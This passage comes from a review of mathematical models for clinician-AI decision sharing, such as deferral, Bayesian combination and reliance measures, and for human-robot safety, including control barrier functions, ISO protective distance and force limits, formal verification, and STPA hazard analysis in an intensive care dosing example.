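Researchers usually test deferral with simulated clinicians, because few datasets record several real clinicians' readings of the same images. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, used a dataset in which up to ten radiologists read 324 chest X-rays with and without AI output. They compared ordinary deferral with a version that adds a third option, passing the case to the radiologist along with the AI's output. They also tested both on two larger datasets, where they simulated the AI and the AI-assisted radiologist.

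| Dataset | Radiologist alone | AI alone | Radiologist shown AI output | Ordinary deferral | Deferral with the third option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collab-CXR (real readings) | 91.9% | 92.0% | 92.3% | 92.0% | 97.5% |
| CheXpert (partly simulated) | 90.2% | 91.0% | 90.1% | 95.0% | 98.8% |
| VinDr-CXR (partly simulated) | 94.0% | 93.3% | 93.9% | 95.3% | 96.9% |

On the real readings, ordinary deferral did no better than the AI alone. The three-way version did far better while passing only 38% of decisions to a radiologist. It scored just as well when its only input was the name of the finding, such as a fracture or an enlarged heart. With just that input, it must be following a fixed list that assigns each finding to the AI, the radiologist or the radiologist with AI output. The department in the earlier example could do the same with its two types of case.

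The five-point gain from such a simple rule needs replication, because the dataset is small and 97.5% is the best result from many combinations of program and inputs. Each X-ray was also read by a different mix of radiologists, so Sun and colleagues had to pool them into one composite reader. In a hospital, the case would go to the radiologist on duty, whose strengths may be quite different from the composite's.

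### Combining two judgements

Bayes' rule combines the doctor's and the AI's judgements, whereas deferral uses only one of them. Suppose half the skin lesions in a clinic are malignant, and the doctor and the AI are each right on 80% of malignant and 80% of benign lesions, with independent errors. A "malignant" judgement from either one multiplies the odds of cancer by 80/20, or 4. If both judge a lesion malignant, the odds are 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. If they disagree, the odds return to 1 to 1, and only their confidence can make one diagnosis more likely than the other.

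*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) presents a model that estimates how much the errors of different judges, whether people or neural networks, overlap, since these errors are rarely independent. In the study, 145 people labelled distorted photographs of animals and objects and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition networks labelled the same 4,800 images. The scores of a person and a network had a correlation of about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 for two people and 0.65 to 0.75 for two networks.

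Their formula shows why this matters. Let a be how clearly one judge's scores separate the right label from the wrong ones. For two equally skilled judges whose scores have correlation ρ, the combined value is

a × √(2 / (1 + ρ))

A second person raises the value by about 8% when ρ is 0.7, while an equally skilled network raises it by about 20% when ρ is 0.4. A network can therefore be a better partner for a person than a second person would be, even if it is somewhat less accurate. In the data, this held only within a fairly narrow band, and the mixed pair lost its advantage when one judge was much weaker.

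Steyvers and colleagues compared a human-AI pair with a pair of people and a pair of neural networks, whereas most work on complementarity compares it with the person alone and the AI alone. Their comparison suits breast screening programmes in which two radiologists read each mammogram, because the practical question there is whether the second reader should be a person or an AI.

Combined accuracy also rose when the model used both judges' confidence and typical mistakes in addition to their labels, from 89.5% to 93.3% on the least distorted images and from 63.6% to 74.8% on the most distorted. Few radiology reports include a confidence rating, but the method in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers, 2021) needs only the person's label, which it combines with the network's probabilities.

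In the photograph experiment, a computer combined the participants' answers with the networks' afterwards, and the participants never saw the networks' output. The result therefore measures how much useful information the two sets of answers contained together. A doctor who sees the AI's answer before making her own decision may use much less of that information.

### Why no fixed rule is safe everywhere

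Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, proved that every reliable rule for combining judges' predictions in effect follows the same judge on every case. They call a fixed rule reliable if it is never less accurate than the worst of the judges, which is a very low standard. A hospital that adopts any other rule without collecting data, such as following whichever judge is more confident, therefore has no guarantee of meeting that standard. The proof assumes that two or more judges each give a probability on a yes-or-no question, and that each judge is calibrated, so that 90% of the patients it rates at 0.9 really are ill. The rule turns these probabilities into a yes or a no, and every error counts the same.

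A small example shows how a sensible rule can fail. Suppose 200 patients fall into four groups:

| Patients | Doctor's probability of illness | AI's probability of illness | Number actually ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 90 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 90 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 40 |

Both judges are calibrated. Each gives 100 patients a 0.9 probability of illness, of whom 90 are ill, and 100 patients a 0.4 probability, of whom 40 are ill. Alone, each classifies 150 of the 200 correctly, or 75%. If the hospital follows the more confident judge, it classifies all 20 disputed patients as ill. None of them is, so its accuracy falls to 70%. Averaging the two probabilities gives 0.65 for each disputed patient and produces the same 20 errors.

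The hospital could learn from records of past cases that disputed patients are healthy. It could then classify patients as ill only when both judges rate them above 0.5, which would raise its accuracy to 80%, better than either judge. But in another hospital with equally well calibrated judges, all the disputed patients might be ill, and the same rule would be 70% accurate.

The theorem's one exception is that following a calibrated judge is always safe when it gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest that one judge make the decisions and the other overrule only obvious errors. A probability of 95% is not enough, because it is an average over all the patients who get that rating and may be far off for those on whom the judges disagree. In the table, 90% of the patients whom the doctor rates at 0.9 are ill, but within that group, none of those whom the AI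 rates at 0.4 are ill.

The theorem does not rule out complementarity, which deferral and Bayesian combination can achieve because they learn from cases that both the doctor and the AI assessed. But it does mean that a hospital cannot learn how to combine doctors and an AI from separate studies of each. The hospital needs records of both assessing the same patients.

### When the clinician does the combining

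Most clinical decision support leaves clinicians to combine the AI's advice with their own knowledge. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models what happens when people do this imperfectly. In this model, the AI's benefit is the value of the information it adds to what the clinician already knows, minus a penalty for how badly the clinician uses that information. If the penalty is larger than the added value, the advice does harm.

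They study the mistake of double-counting. Suppose the doctor and the AI in the skin clinic judge the lesion from the same photograph and always make the same errors. Two assessments of "malignant" are then no stronger evidence than one, and the probability of cancer is 80%. A doctor who treats them as independent evidence will estimate it at 94%. If she operates only above 90%, the AI's advice will lead her to operate when she should have ordered another test.

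What happens as the AI improves depends on how much of its information the clinician already has:

- **Little overlap:** the advice helps even a clinician who double-counts.
- **Moderate overlap:** a weak AI makes the clinician worse and the hospital should withhold it, but a stronger one produces complementarity.
- **Heavy overlap:** the advice never helps, and the best choice jumps from the clinician alone to the AI alone.

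In the first two cases as well, the AI alone eventually becomes the best choice if it keeps improving and people keep using it in the same way. Amin and colleagues also find that overlap stays roughly constant as an AI improves if it draws on a fixed pool of sources. A doctor may therefore still double-count evidence when a better AI reads the same photograph. An AI that also used the patient's earlier photographs or genetic results, which the doctor had not seen, could add new information.

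### Measuring reliance

To apply these models to real clinicians, researchers need to measure how far people follow advice. Weight of advice does this for numerical estimates:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

If a doctor first puts a patient's risk at 40%, the AI estimates 80% and the doctor settles on 50%, she has moved 10 of the 40 points toward the AI's estimate, so the weight of advice is 0.25. A weight of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. In *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death*, clinicians estimated how likely patients with advanced cancer were to die soon. They gave an average weight of 0.44 to advice from an algorithm and 0.31 to advice from another clinician.

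The measure is undefined when the advice matches the initial estimate. It also depends on the cases, because people tend to give less weight to advice that is further from their own view, according to earlier research described in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*. Two hospitals whose doctors trust the AI equally could therefore report different weights. A high weight may be good or bad, depending on whether the advice was right. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) makes the same point about switch fraction, the share of disagreements in which people change their answer to match the AI.

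Measuring appropriate reliance takes two separate rates. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses these:

- **Relative AI reliance:** of the cases in which the person was first wrong and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
- **Relative self-reliance:** of the cases in which the person was first right and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person kept the original answer.

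Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, measured how 223 dermatologists responded to AI advice when classifying images of skin lesions. When the dermatologists were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the AI's answer in 139 of 1,384 cases, or 10%. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 487 of 569 cases, or 86%.

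The AI hardly improved accuracy because the dermatologists gained 139 correct answers with it but lost 82, a net gain of 57 in about 5,350 decisions, or 1%. The team was also less accurate than the AI alone, since dermatologists rightly rejected wrong advice in 487 cases but rejected correct advice in 1,245. For a yes-or-no question, a team is more accurate than its AI only if it rejects wrong advice in more cases than it rejects correct advice. Küper and colleagues controlled when the advice was wrong, so the gap between the team and the AI does not describe a real product.

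Researchers have not agreed on a standard measure of appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured it objectively and found three different definitions. Twenty of the 22 used novices as participants, and twenty collected each person's own answer before showing the advice, as both rates require. In many clinics the AI's marks appear together with the image, so there is no initial answer from which to calculate either rate.

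### Reasoning, memory and attention

The models so far cover a single decision, but clinical teams also have to remember what they know, notice changes and decide who acts. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) organises these jobs under reasoning, memory and attention, with a governance layer that links them. The framework contains no equations.

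In reasoning, the AI checks for inconsistencies and proposes alternatives, while people weigh values and answer for the decision. In memory, the AI retrieves past cases and tracks who knows what, while people check its sources and add knowledge nobody has written down. In attention, the AI monitors routine signals without tiring, while people deal with unusual ones. People mainly handle governance, deciding who has authority and when to escalate a problem, with the AI helping them follow the procedure and keeping a log. In an intensive care unit, for example, the AI might detect that a patient's kidney function is falling and find a record of an earlier bad reaction to a drug. The doctor would then decide whether the drug is still worth the risk.

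Gonzalez and colleagues expect the largest gains on complex, uncertain tasks where people and AI make different errors, which agrees with the mathematical models. AI alone often does best on highly structured tasks, and people keep an advantage where much of the context is unwritten. They advise teams to set goals, divide roles, build shared records, plan how people will question the AI, and train together. They also recommend setting confidence thresholds at which a case goes to a person. Their framework cannot supply the threshold values, though a deferral model could.

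Gonzalez and colleagues want people to keep authority over critical decisions because an AI cannot bear responsibility. This conflicts with a deferral rule that minimises errors, which would give the AI every case on which it is more accurate, however serious. A hospital can reconcile the two by excluding some decisions from deferral, though this causes some extra errors. Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that most evidence on complementarity comes from laboratories, small deployments and early prototypes, so the framework is better used as a checklist than to predict which teams will succeed.

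### What the models leave out

Deferral models usually treat the clinician's accuracy as fixed, but it can change as the clinician works with an AI. A doctor who sees how the AI's advice turns out may learn when to trust it, and one who rarely reads normal images may lose skill. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-analysed a meta-analysis of 74 studies which had found that human-AI combinations did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Only ten of the studies told participants whether their answers were right. Results tended to be better in those ten, but none of the studies varied feedback experimentally. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) similarly criticises existing frameworks for human-AI teams, most of which treat a team as fixed although its roles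 change as it works.

Clinicians also tire, which can make them less accurate. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a mammography study of 197 radiologists in which specificity, the share of healthy women they correctly cleared, fell from about 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. Their program adjusts for such changes by tracking whether the clinician's recent answers were right. On chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist, it raised the AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, from 0.792 to 0.836.

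Mou and colleagues based the simulated radiologist on a real study of fatigue, but exaggerated the fatigue to make the methods easier to tell apart. Their program receives the clinician's results only on cases it defers. If it classifies a radiologist as tired and stops sending her cases, it cannot detect when she has recovered. The program also gives the AI more work when the clinician is least able to catch the AI's errors, and a hospital could use the program's records to monitor staff.

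The mix of cases can also shift, although Mou and colleagues assume it is fixed. Suppose the radiology department in the first example begins to see 80% type A cases instead of 50%. The radiologist's overall accuracy rises to 86% and the AI's falls to 78.4%, although neither has changed in accuracy on either type of case. The team must now beat the radiologist to be complementary, which requires r to exceed about 0.73. A routing method that is right 65% of the time would have produced a complementary team before the shift, but not after it. The department could miss the change if it tracked only the team's overall accuracy, which would stay almost the same, at about 84.5%.

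Most of these models include only one person, but several clinicians often share a case. Under Steyvers and colleagues' formula, if two radiologists read separately and their judgements have a correlation of 0.7, the second reading raises the combined value by 8%. If both see the same AI marks before they decide, the marks may pull them towards the same mistakes. If that raised the correlation to 0.9, the second reading would add less than 3%. A department could preserve the benefit of the second reading by showing the marks only after each radiologist has recorded a judgement, which would also supply the initial answers that the reliance measures need.

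## Mathematical models of robots acting alongside people

A radiologist can take minutes to combine their own judgement with a diagnostic program's output. A surgeon and a robot holding the same instrument have to combine their commands many times a second, and a bad combination can injure the patient immediately. Models of human-robot teams therefore describe motion, distance and force. Engineers use them to limit what a robot may do near people and to prove, under stated assumptions, that it will stay within those limits.

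### Sharing control of one tool

In shared control, a computer takes a weighted average of the person's command and the robot's:

u = (1 − a) × u(human) + a × u(robot)

Here u is the command the tool follows, such as a velocity or a target position, and a is the robot's share of that command, between 0 and 1. At a = 0 the person steers alone, as in most robotic surgery, and at a = 1 the robot steers alone. Setting a is therefore a form of function allocation, and a can change from moment to moment.

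Choosing a is the difficult part. *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020) simply fixed it at 0.5. *Blending Primitive Policies in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation* (2022) lists what it ought to depend on, including the task, the user's skill, intentions and preferences, and the robot's uncertainty about its own plan. Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions*, let it depend on D, the distance between the person's target and the robot's. In simplified notation, their rule is

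a = 1 / (1 + e^((D − D₀)/w))

where D₀ is the disagreement at which the two have equal shares, and w sets how sharply the shares change. If D₀ is 20 cm and w is 5 cm, the robot has a 98% share when the targets coincide and a 2% share when they are 40 cm apart.

Reducing the robot's share of control as disagreement grows keeps the person in charge during a dispute, whoever is right. If a surgeon's hand slips, the disagreement grows and the robot's share falls just when its help would be most useful. A deferral rule instead compares how likely each side is to be right.

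A more basic flaw is that averaging two safe paths can produce a collision. Suppose a bar 10 cm wide stands in the tool's path. The person aims to pass 10 cm to the left of its centre and the robot 10 cm to the right, so each would clear the bar by 5 cm. The averaged path passes 10 × (2a − 1) cm to the right of centre, so the tool hits the bar for any a between 0.25 and 0.75. The two targets are 20 cm apart, so the rule above gives a = 0.5 and steers the tool into the middle of the bar.

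*Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) pointed out that averaging two safe paths can give an unsafe one. This can happen even when the person steers well. *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) used a program to search for simulated situations in which shared control fails. The program found many collisions, including some with a nearly perfect simulated user that happened because the user and the robot had steered to opposite sides of an obstacle.

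*Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (2016) attributes the problem with averaging the person's and robot's commands to an assumption that each will do only one thing. A planner that kept "pass on the left" as a second option for the robot could choose it when the person goes left. The simpler and more common remedy is to keep averaging the commands and check the result.

### Safety filters

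A safety filter sits between the blended command and the motors. It passes safe commands unchanged and alters unsafe ones as little as possible. Many filters use a control barrier function, h(x), where x is the state of the robot and its surroundings, such as their positions and speeds. The function is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative in unsafe states. For a robot that must stay 0.5 m from a person, h can be the distance between them minus 0.5 m. The filter permits a command only if

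rate of change of h ≥ −k × h

where k is a positive constant that the designer chooses. Far from the boundary h may fall quickly, and at the boundary it may not fall at all. Under this condition h never drops below h(0) × e^(−kt), which approaches zero without reaching it. *A Learning-Based Framework for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023) gives the general theorem: a sufficiently smooth controller that always meets the condition keeps the system in the safe set.

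The filter outputs the permitted command nearest to the desired one. Suppose k is 2 per second and the robot is 0.7 m from a person standing still, so h is 0.2 m. The robot may then approach at no more than 0.4 m/s. If the desired command is to approach at 0.8 m/s while moving sideways, the filter halves the approach speed and leaves the sideways motion unchanged.

If the person starts walking towards the robot at 1.0 m/s, the robot must retreat at 0.6 m/s or faster. If its motors can reach only 0.3 m/s, or there is a wall behind it, no permitted command exists. The theorem does not cover this case, because it requires at least one permitted command in every safe state. A distance function that meets the theorem's conditions near a stationary patient may therefore fail them near a walking one.

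Parma, Tonola and colleagues use a more cautious h in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026). Their program uses the person's measured speed and acceleration to predict how close the person and the robot arm would come if the arm braked immediately, then subtracts a margin of 0.25 m. They tested it in 15,000-second simulations of a repeated pick-and-place task, using recorded human motion. A conventional controller, which kept to its path and could only slow down or stop, completed 41 laps. Their preferred design completed 789 and reached 93% of its waypoints. A version free to leave its path completed 994, but reached only 63% of its waypoints and swung into the operator's workspace.

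Parma and colleagues write that the method mathematically guarantees safety, but their test on a real arm showed limits to that guarantee. When the person moved towards the arm at high speed, h fell below zero. The arm braked and then backed away, but it could not reverse at once. The simulations used a recorded person who could not react to the robot, so the lap counts are weak evidence of how the controller would perform with someone who steps aside or leans in to look.

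The theorem also assumes continuous control, but computers apply the filter in steps. Guler and colleagues put a filter after the blend and simulated an arm reaching through a shelf along a path that deliberately cut into the frame. The arm averaged 44.1 collisions with no obstacle avoidance, 19.3 when collisions only added a penalty to its score, and 16.8 with the filter. With moving obstacles, the arm had more collisions with the filter than with the penalty (2.05 against 1.55) but spent less time in contact. Some contacts remained because the program approximated the condition at each step. *Can I join you?* (2026), on groups of humanoid robots, therefore calls its filter a safety intervention and says it does not guarantee that collisions will be avoided.

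Ten people then steered Guler and colleagues' simulated arm in virtual reality. Sharing control with the robot tended to increase collisions when the filter was off, and adding the filter reduced them. Collisions were fewest when people steered alone with the filter on. Guler and colleagues did not claim that these differences were statistically significant, but the pattern suggests that the filter did more for safety than the robot's help with steering.

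A filter also changes who has authority, because the person steers inside the safe set and the filter takes over at its boundary. If the blended command points at the middle of the bar, the filter stops the tool in front of it, because passing on the left and passing on the right are equally far from that command. A surgeon who needed to cross a boundary to reach a bleeding vessel would need a way to override the filter. When safety limits conflict, the designer has to rank them in advance, as in *Control Barrier Functions Solved with Hierarchical Quadratic Programming* (2026).

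### Keeping a protective distance

Factory engineers have a simpler tool. In speed and separation monitoring, sensors track the person, and the robot slows or stops before the person can reach it. The international standards body ISO published a formula for the necessary distance in 2016, in a technical specification called ISO/TS 15066:

Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

The table gives a worked example for a person walking at 1.6 m/s towards a robot that moves at 1.0 m/s, takes 0.1 s to react and another 0.3 s to stop, and travels 0.15 m while braking. The allowances are illustrative.

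| Term | What it covers | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sh | The person's movement until the robot has stopped | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m |
| Sr | The robot's movement before it starts to brake | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
| Ss | The robot's movement while braking | given | 0.15 m |
| C + Zd + Zr | How far a body part can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it, plus errors in locating the person and the robot | given | 0.20 m |
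| Sp | Protective distance | sum | 1.09 m |

The robot must begin stopping when the person is about 1.1 m away. More than half of this distance is the person's own movement (Sh), so it depends heavily on the assumed walking speed. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumed 0.8 m/s because its workspace was small. This assumption halves Sh and is safe only if nobody in the workspace moves faster.

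A slower robot can work closer to people. At 0.5 m/s, with the same braking force, the robot in the table would stop in 0.15 s and about 0.04 m, and the protective distance would fall to 0.69 m. Many systems therefore reduce speed gradually. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a robot that runs at full speed when nobody is inside an outer warning field, slows in proportion as a person comes nearer, and stops when the person enters an inner protective field. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a system that recalculates the protective distance around each part of a robot arm every 0.1 s. With this system, production took 11% longer than it would have with no safety stops.

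The inputs can also drift after installation. In an example from *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), weaker brakes, a 60 ms slower reaction and greater sensor uncertainty raise the required distance from about 1.9 m to 2.86 m. The weaker brakes account for 0.70 m of the increase. A robot that still used the original figure would let people come almost a metre too close, even with no fault in its software.

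### Limiting power and force

A robot that hands over instruments or helps a patient to stand can't keep a metre away. It can instead use power and force limiting, which permits contact but keeps it too weak to injure. Engineers distinguish a passing blow, after which the body part can recoil, from clamping, in which the robot traps the body part against something.

For a passing blow, a simple model treats the body part as a spring. If m is the effective moving mass of the robot and the body part together, and s is the spring's stiffness, the peak force is

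F = v × √(m × s)

With a force limit of 150 N, an effective mass of 4 kg and a stiffness of 10,000 N/m, the robot may move at up to 0.75 m/s. A heavier load that raised the effective mass to 9 kg would lower the speed limit to 0.5 m/s. Speed limits protect less against clamping, because a slow motor can keep pushing until the robot detects the contact and stops or lets go.

Force isn't the only danger either, since a gentle push on a needle can still pierce skin. Designers can round edges and widen and pad contact surfaces, but a surgical tool has to be sharp. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) judge in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* that keeping robots and people apart will often remain the better choice for faster work.

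### What the robot standards cover

The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers its installation in a workplace. The 2011 edition named four ways for people and robots to work together, including separation monitoring and force limiting, but did not explain how to implement them. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 edition absorbs ISO/TS 15066 and makes the following changes:

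- The protective distance formula is now a binding part of the standard.
- Installers who rely on force limiting must measure the force and pressure of contact. The standard gives limits for 29 regions of the body, which come from pain thresholds, but lists them in an annex for information only.
- Installers must assess the risk of cyberattack and protect the controls against unauthorised access.
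- A new binding table sets the minimum reliability of each safety function.

According to ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*, Part 1 also sorts robots into two classes with different requirements for their safety functions. None of this applies directly to a hospital ward, because ISO (2025) excludes medical uses, the healthcare of a person and service robots in places open to the public, although it treats laboratory automation as industrial. ANSI notes that designers of other robots can still use the principles. For example, a hospital could calculate a protective distance for a delivery robot, but meeting ISO 10218 would not show that the robot was safe around patients.

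The ISO standard for personal care robots is 12 years old, and IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) reports that ISO is revising it. The proposed text covers hazards and risk assessment, but the technology policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee criticises it for setting no limits and prescribing no tests.

Every calculation above assumes that a robot can stop safely, which is harder for walking robots. A factory arm stops when a switch cuts its power, but a two-legged robot without power falls over, possibly onto someone. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, studied this at Siemens with a small humanoid in a work area whose open side had a light curtain, a sensor that detects anyone crossing it. The robot had to keep its balance while halting, which took 0.3 to 1.0 s. If one foot was in the air,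 it generally had to finish the step first, and stopping too suddenly could make it fall.

The worst-case total, including detection and communication delays, was about 1.1 s. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 1.76 m in that time, compared with 0.64 m for the arm in the table. The robot reached a balanced standstill in all 12 trials in which the team cut its communication link. However, Ding and colleagues could certify only the equipment outside the robot, because nobody has established how often the balancing software fails.

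Standards for such robots are still in preparation. ISO lists ISO 25785-1, on industrial robots that balance actively, as a committee draft under consultation. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a component maker in the working group, dates the start of the work to July 2025 and gives a three-year timeline, which would mean publication in about 2028. The draft excludes medical robots and places open to the public, so it would not cover a humanoid nurse assistant either.

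According to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026), China's industry ministry set that target in an August 2026 proposal, with 2028 as the deadline. On 2 December it announced plans for mandatory national standards (周 and 张, *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, 2026). One would cover ethical design, including a rule that users must confirm intimate physical contact beforehand, and eight others would cover areas including mechanical and electrical safety. The ministry was asking for comments on whether to start these projects, so the standards will take some time.

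### Verifying a robot together with a patient

Distance and force rules treat the person as a body moving at a certain speed, but formal verification can include more than that. Engineers write a mathematical model of the robot and its surroundings, then use software to check whether the model can reach a bad state, or how likely it is to reach one.

Lestingi, Askarpour and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Model Checking of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, modelled a robot leading a patient along a hospital corridor. They used hybrid automata, which are diagrams of the modes something can be in, with equations for what changes in each mode and conditions for switching to another. The robot's modes include idle, moving and recharging. The patient rests, walks or passes out. While the patient walks, fatigue F rises from 0 towards 1:

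F = 1 − e^(−λt)

In the model, λ is 0.005 per second, so F reaches 0.78 after five minutes and about 0.99 after 15, which is treated as exhaustion. Rest reduces F at a similar rate. The robot walks at 0.65 m/s and stops and starts at random, without regard to the patient.

The software runs the model many times and counts how often the patient passes out while the robot is moving. In general, about 740 random runs are enough to estimate a probability to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. The patient hardly ever passed out in the first five minutes, but the probability exceeded 90% after two hours. These figures assume an endless corridor and a particular rate of tiring, so they do not predict what would happen to real patients. However, they reveal a design fault before anyone builds the robot, and Lestingi and colleagues proposed that the robot should monitor fatigue and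 wait when the patient needs rest.

*Formal Verification of Human-Robot Interaction in Healthcare Scenarios* (Lestingi, Askarpour and colleagues, 2020), by the same four researchers, makes the automata stochastic to represent the variability of human behaviour. The user describes a scenario in a simple format, and the software builds the model and estimates the probability that the robot's mission succeeds. If that probability is too low, the user changes the plan and tries again. For example, a hospital could compare escorting a frail patient directly to the consulting room with a route that includes a rest, without trying either on a real patient.

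Later work made the model of the person less idealised. *Analyzing the Impact of Human Errors on Interactive Service Robotic Scenarios* (Lestingi, Manglaviti and colleagues) added human errors. *Formal Modeling and Verification of Multi-Robot Interactive Scenarios in Service Settings* (Lestingi, Sbrolli and colleagues, 2022) added multiple robots, as well as people who work in close contact with a robot or compete with it. *Model-Driven Development of Formally Verified Human-Robot Interactions* (Lestingi, 2021) used records of the robot in operation to update the model of the person. That update matters most for safety, because a wrong model of the patient can produce a precise but misleading probability.

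Recent successors also cover imperfect sensing and help with dressing:

- *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (2025) calculates the probability that a farm robot injures someone with ultraviolet light as it moves between rows of crops. The model includes the robot's imperfect detection of people.
- *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models* (2025) links separate models, so that a model of the user's condition supplies probabilities to a model of a robot that helps the user dress.
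- *Symbolic Runtime Verification and Adaptive Decision-Making for Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2025) monitors the task while it happens and adjusts the robot's behaviour.
- *Plenty to FRET About* (2026) starts from an analysis of the hazards of robot-assisted dressing and turns it into formal requirements that software can check.

### What the proofs assume

A barrier function guarantees that a modelled system stays within a set of states the designer defined as safe. Verification by repeated simulation gives only an estimate with a margin of error, and ruling out rare harms this way takes many runs. For example, being 95% confident that a patient collapses in fewer than one mission in 100,000 requires about 300,000 runs without a collapse. Both results apply to the model, and they hold on a ward only if the model is right about sensing, human movement and harm.

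A safety filter acts on measured distance. If a camera places a person 0.4 m further away than they are, a robot with a total allowance of 0.2 m will stop too late while its calculations show no violation. Research systems often avoid this problem. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) compares recent safety filters for humanoids and notes that one assumes the layout of its surroundings and another uses a headset to locate obstacles. The paper's own robot uses a body-mounted camera, which is closer to what a hospital robot would have to rely on, but a bed curtain or a colleague can block its view.

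Human movement is harder to bound. If someone runs at 3 m/s towards the robot in the table, the protective distance rises from 1.09 m to 1.65 m. Parma and colleagues assume that a person's acceleration stays constant while the robot brakes, and rely on the margin to cover the error. A patient who trips, or a nurse who lunges to catch one, may break that assumption when a collision is most likely. Designers can assume faster movement, but the robot will then stop more often, and staff may work around it.

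Most of these models also define harm as contact, or as contact above a certain force. A robot can avoid such contact and still harm someone, for example by startling a frail patient who then falls, blocking the way to a resuscitation trolley, or keeping its protective distance from a patient who needs steadying. Engineers can include other harms, as they did in the fatigue model and the farm robot model, but only those they have already thought of.

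## Hazard analysis and safety cases

Hazard analysis is an organised search for the harms that models like those in the previous section leave out. Before a hospital uses a system, analysts examine its design, ask how each part of the work could lead to harm, and write requirements to prevent it. A safety case then presents the argument and evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

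Many older hazard analysis methods look for parts that break. In failure mode and effects analysis, for example, engineers list a machine's components and work out what follows if each one fails. This suits the motor of an infusion pump, but it suits a doctor working with an AI less well, because a patient can be harmed even when every component works as intended.

### STPA, step by step

Nancy Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) at MIT to find unsafe control as well as broken parts. Suppose an intensive care unit plans to use an AI that recommends doses of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. A doctor accepts or overrides the recommendation, and a nurse sets the infusion pump to the dose the doctor orders.

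The analysts start with losses, or unacceptable outcomes, which here are the patient's death or lasting organ damage. They then name the hazards, which are system states that would lead to a loss in bad enough conditions. The patient's blood pressure may stay too low to supply the organs, or rise high enough to cause bleeding or a stroke.

Next they draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls each process and what feedback each controller receives. The AI advises the doctor, the doctor instructs the nurse, the nurse sets the pump, and the drug changes the patient's blood pressure. In the other direction, a sensor in an artery sends the pressure to the bedside monitor, which copies it to the electronic record. Both the AI and the doctor read the record, and the doctor is often at a workstation outside the room.

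The analysts then check each control action for circumstances in which it would create a hazard. STPA lists four ways this can happen, and the table applies them to the doctor's order to raise the dose.

| How the action can be unsafe | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The doctor leaves the dose alone while the pressure is dangerously low | Pressure too low |
| Given when harmful | The doctor raises the dose when the pressure has already recovered | Pressure too high |
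| Too early, too late or out of order | The doctor raises the dose an hour after the pressure fell | Pressure too low |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The higher dose keeps running after the patient no longer needs it | Pressure too high |

The last step is to search for causes. Suppose that at 14:00 the patient's mean blood pressure is 52 mmHg, below the traditional target of 65, and the doctor orders more vasopressor. The connection between the monitor and the record then fails. By 14:40 the pressure has recovered to 80, but the latest figure in the record is still 52, so the AI recommends another increase. The doctor sees the low pressure and the matching recommendation at the workstation and accepts the increase. The patient's pressure then climbs towards a dangerous level.

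The AI's advice was correct for a pressure of 52, the pump delivered the dose the nurse set, and the doctor had full authority to override. But the doctor got no feedback on how old the reading was. The nurse could see the true pressure on the bedside monitor but had no authority to change the order, so the patient's safety depended on the nurse being in the room and speaking up.

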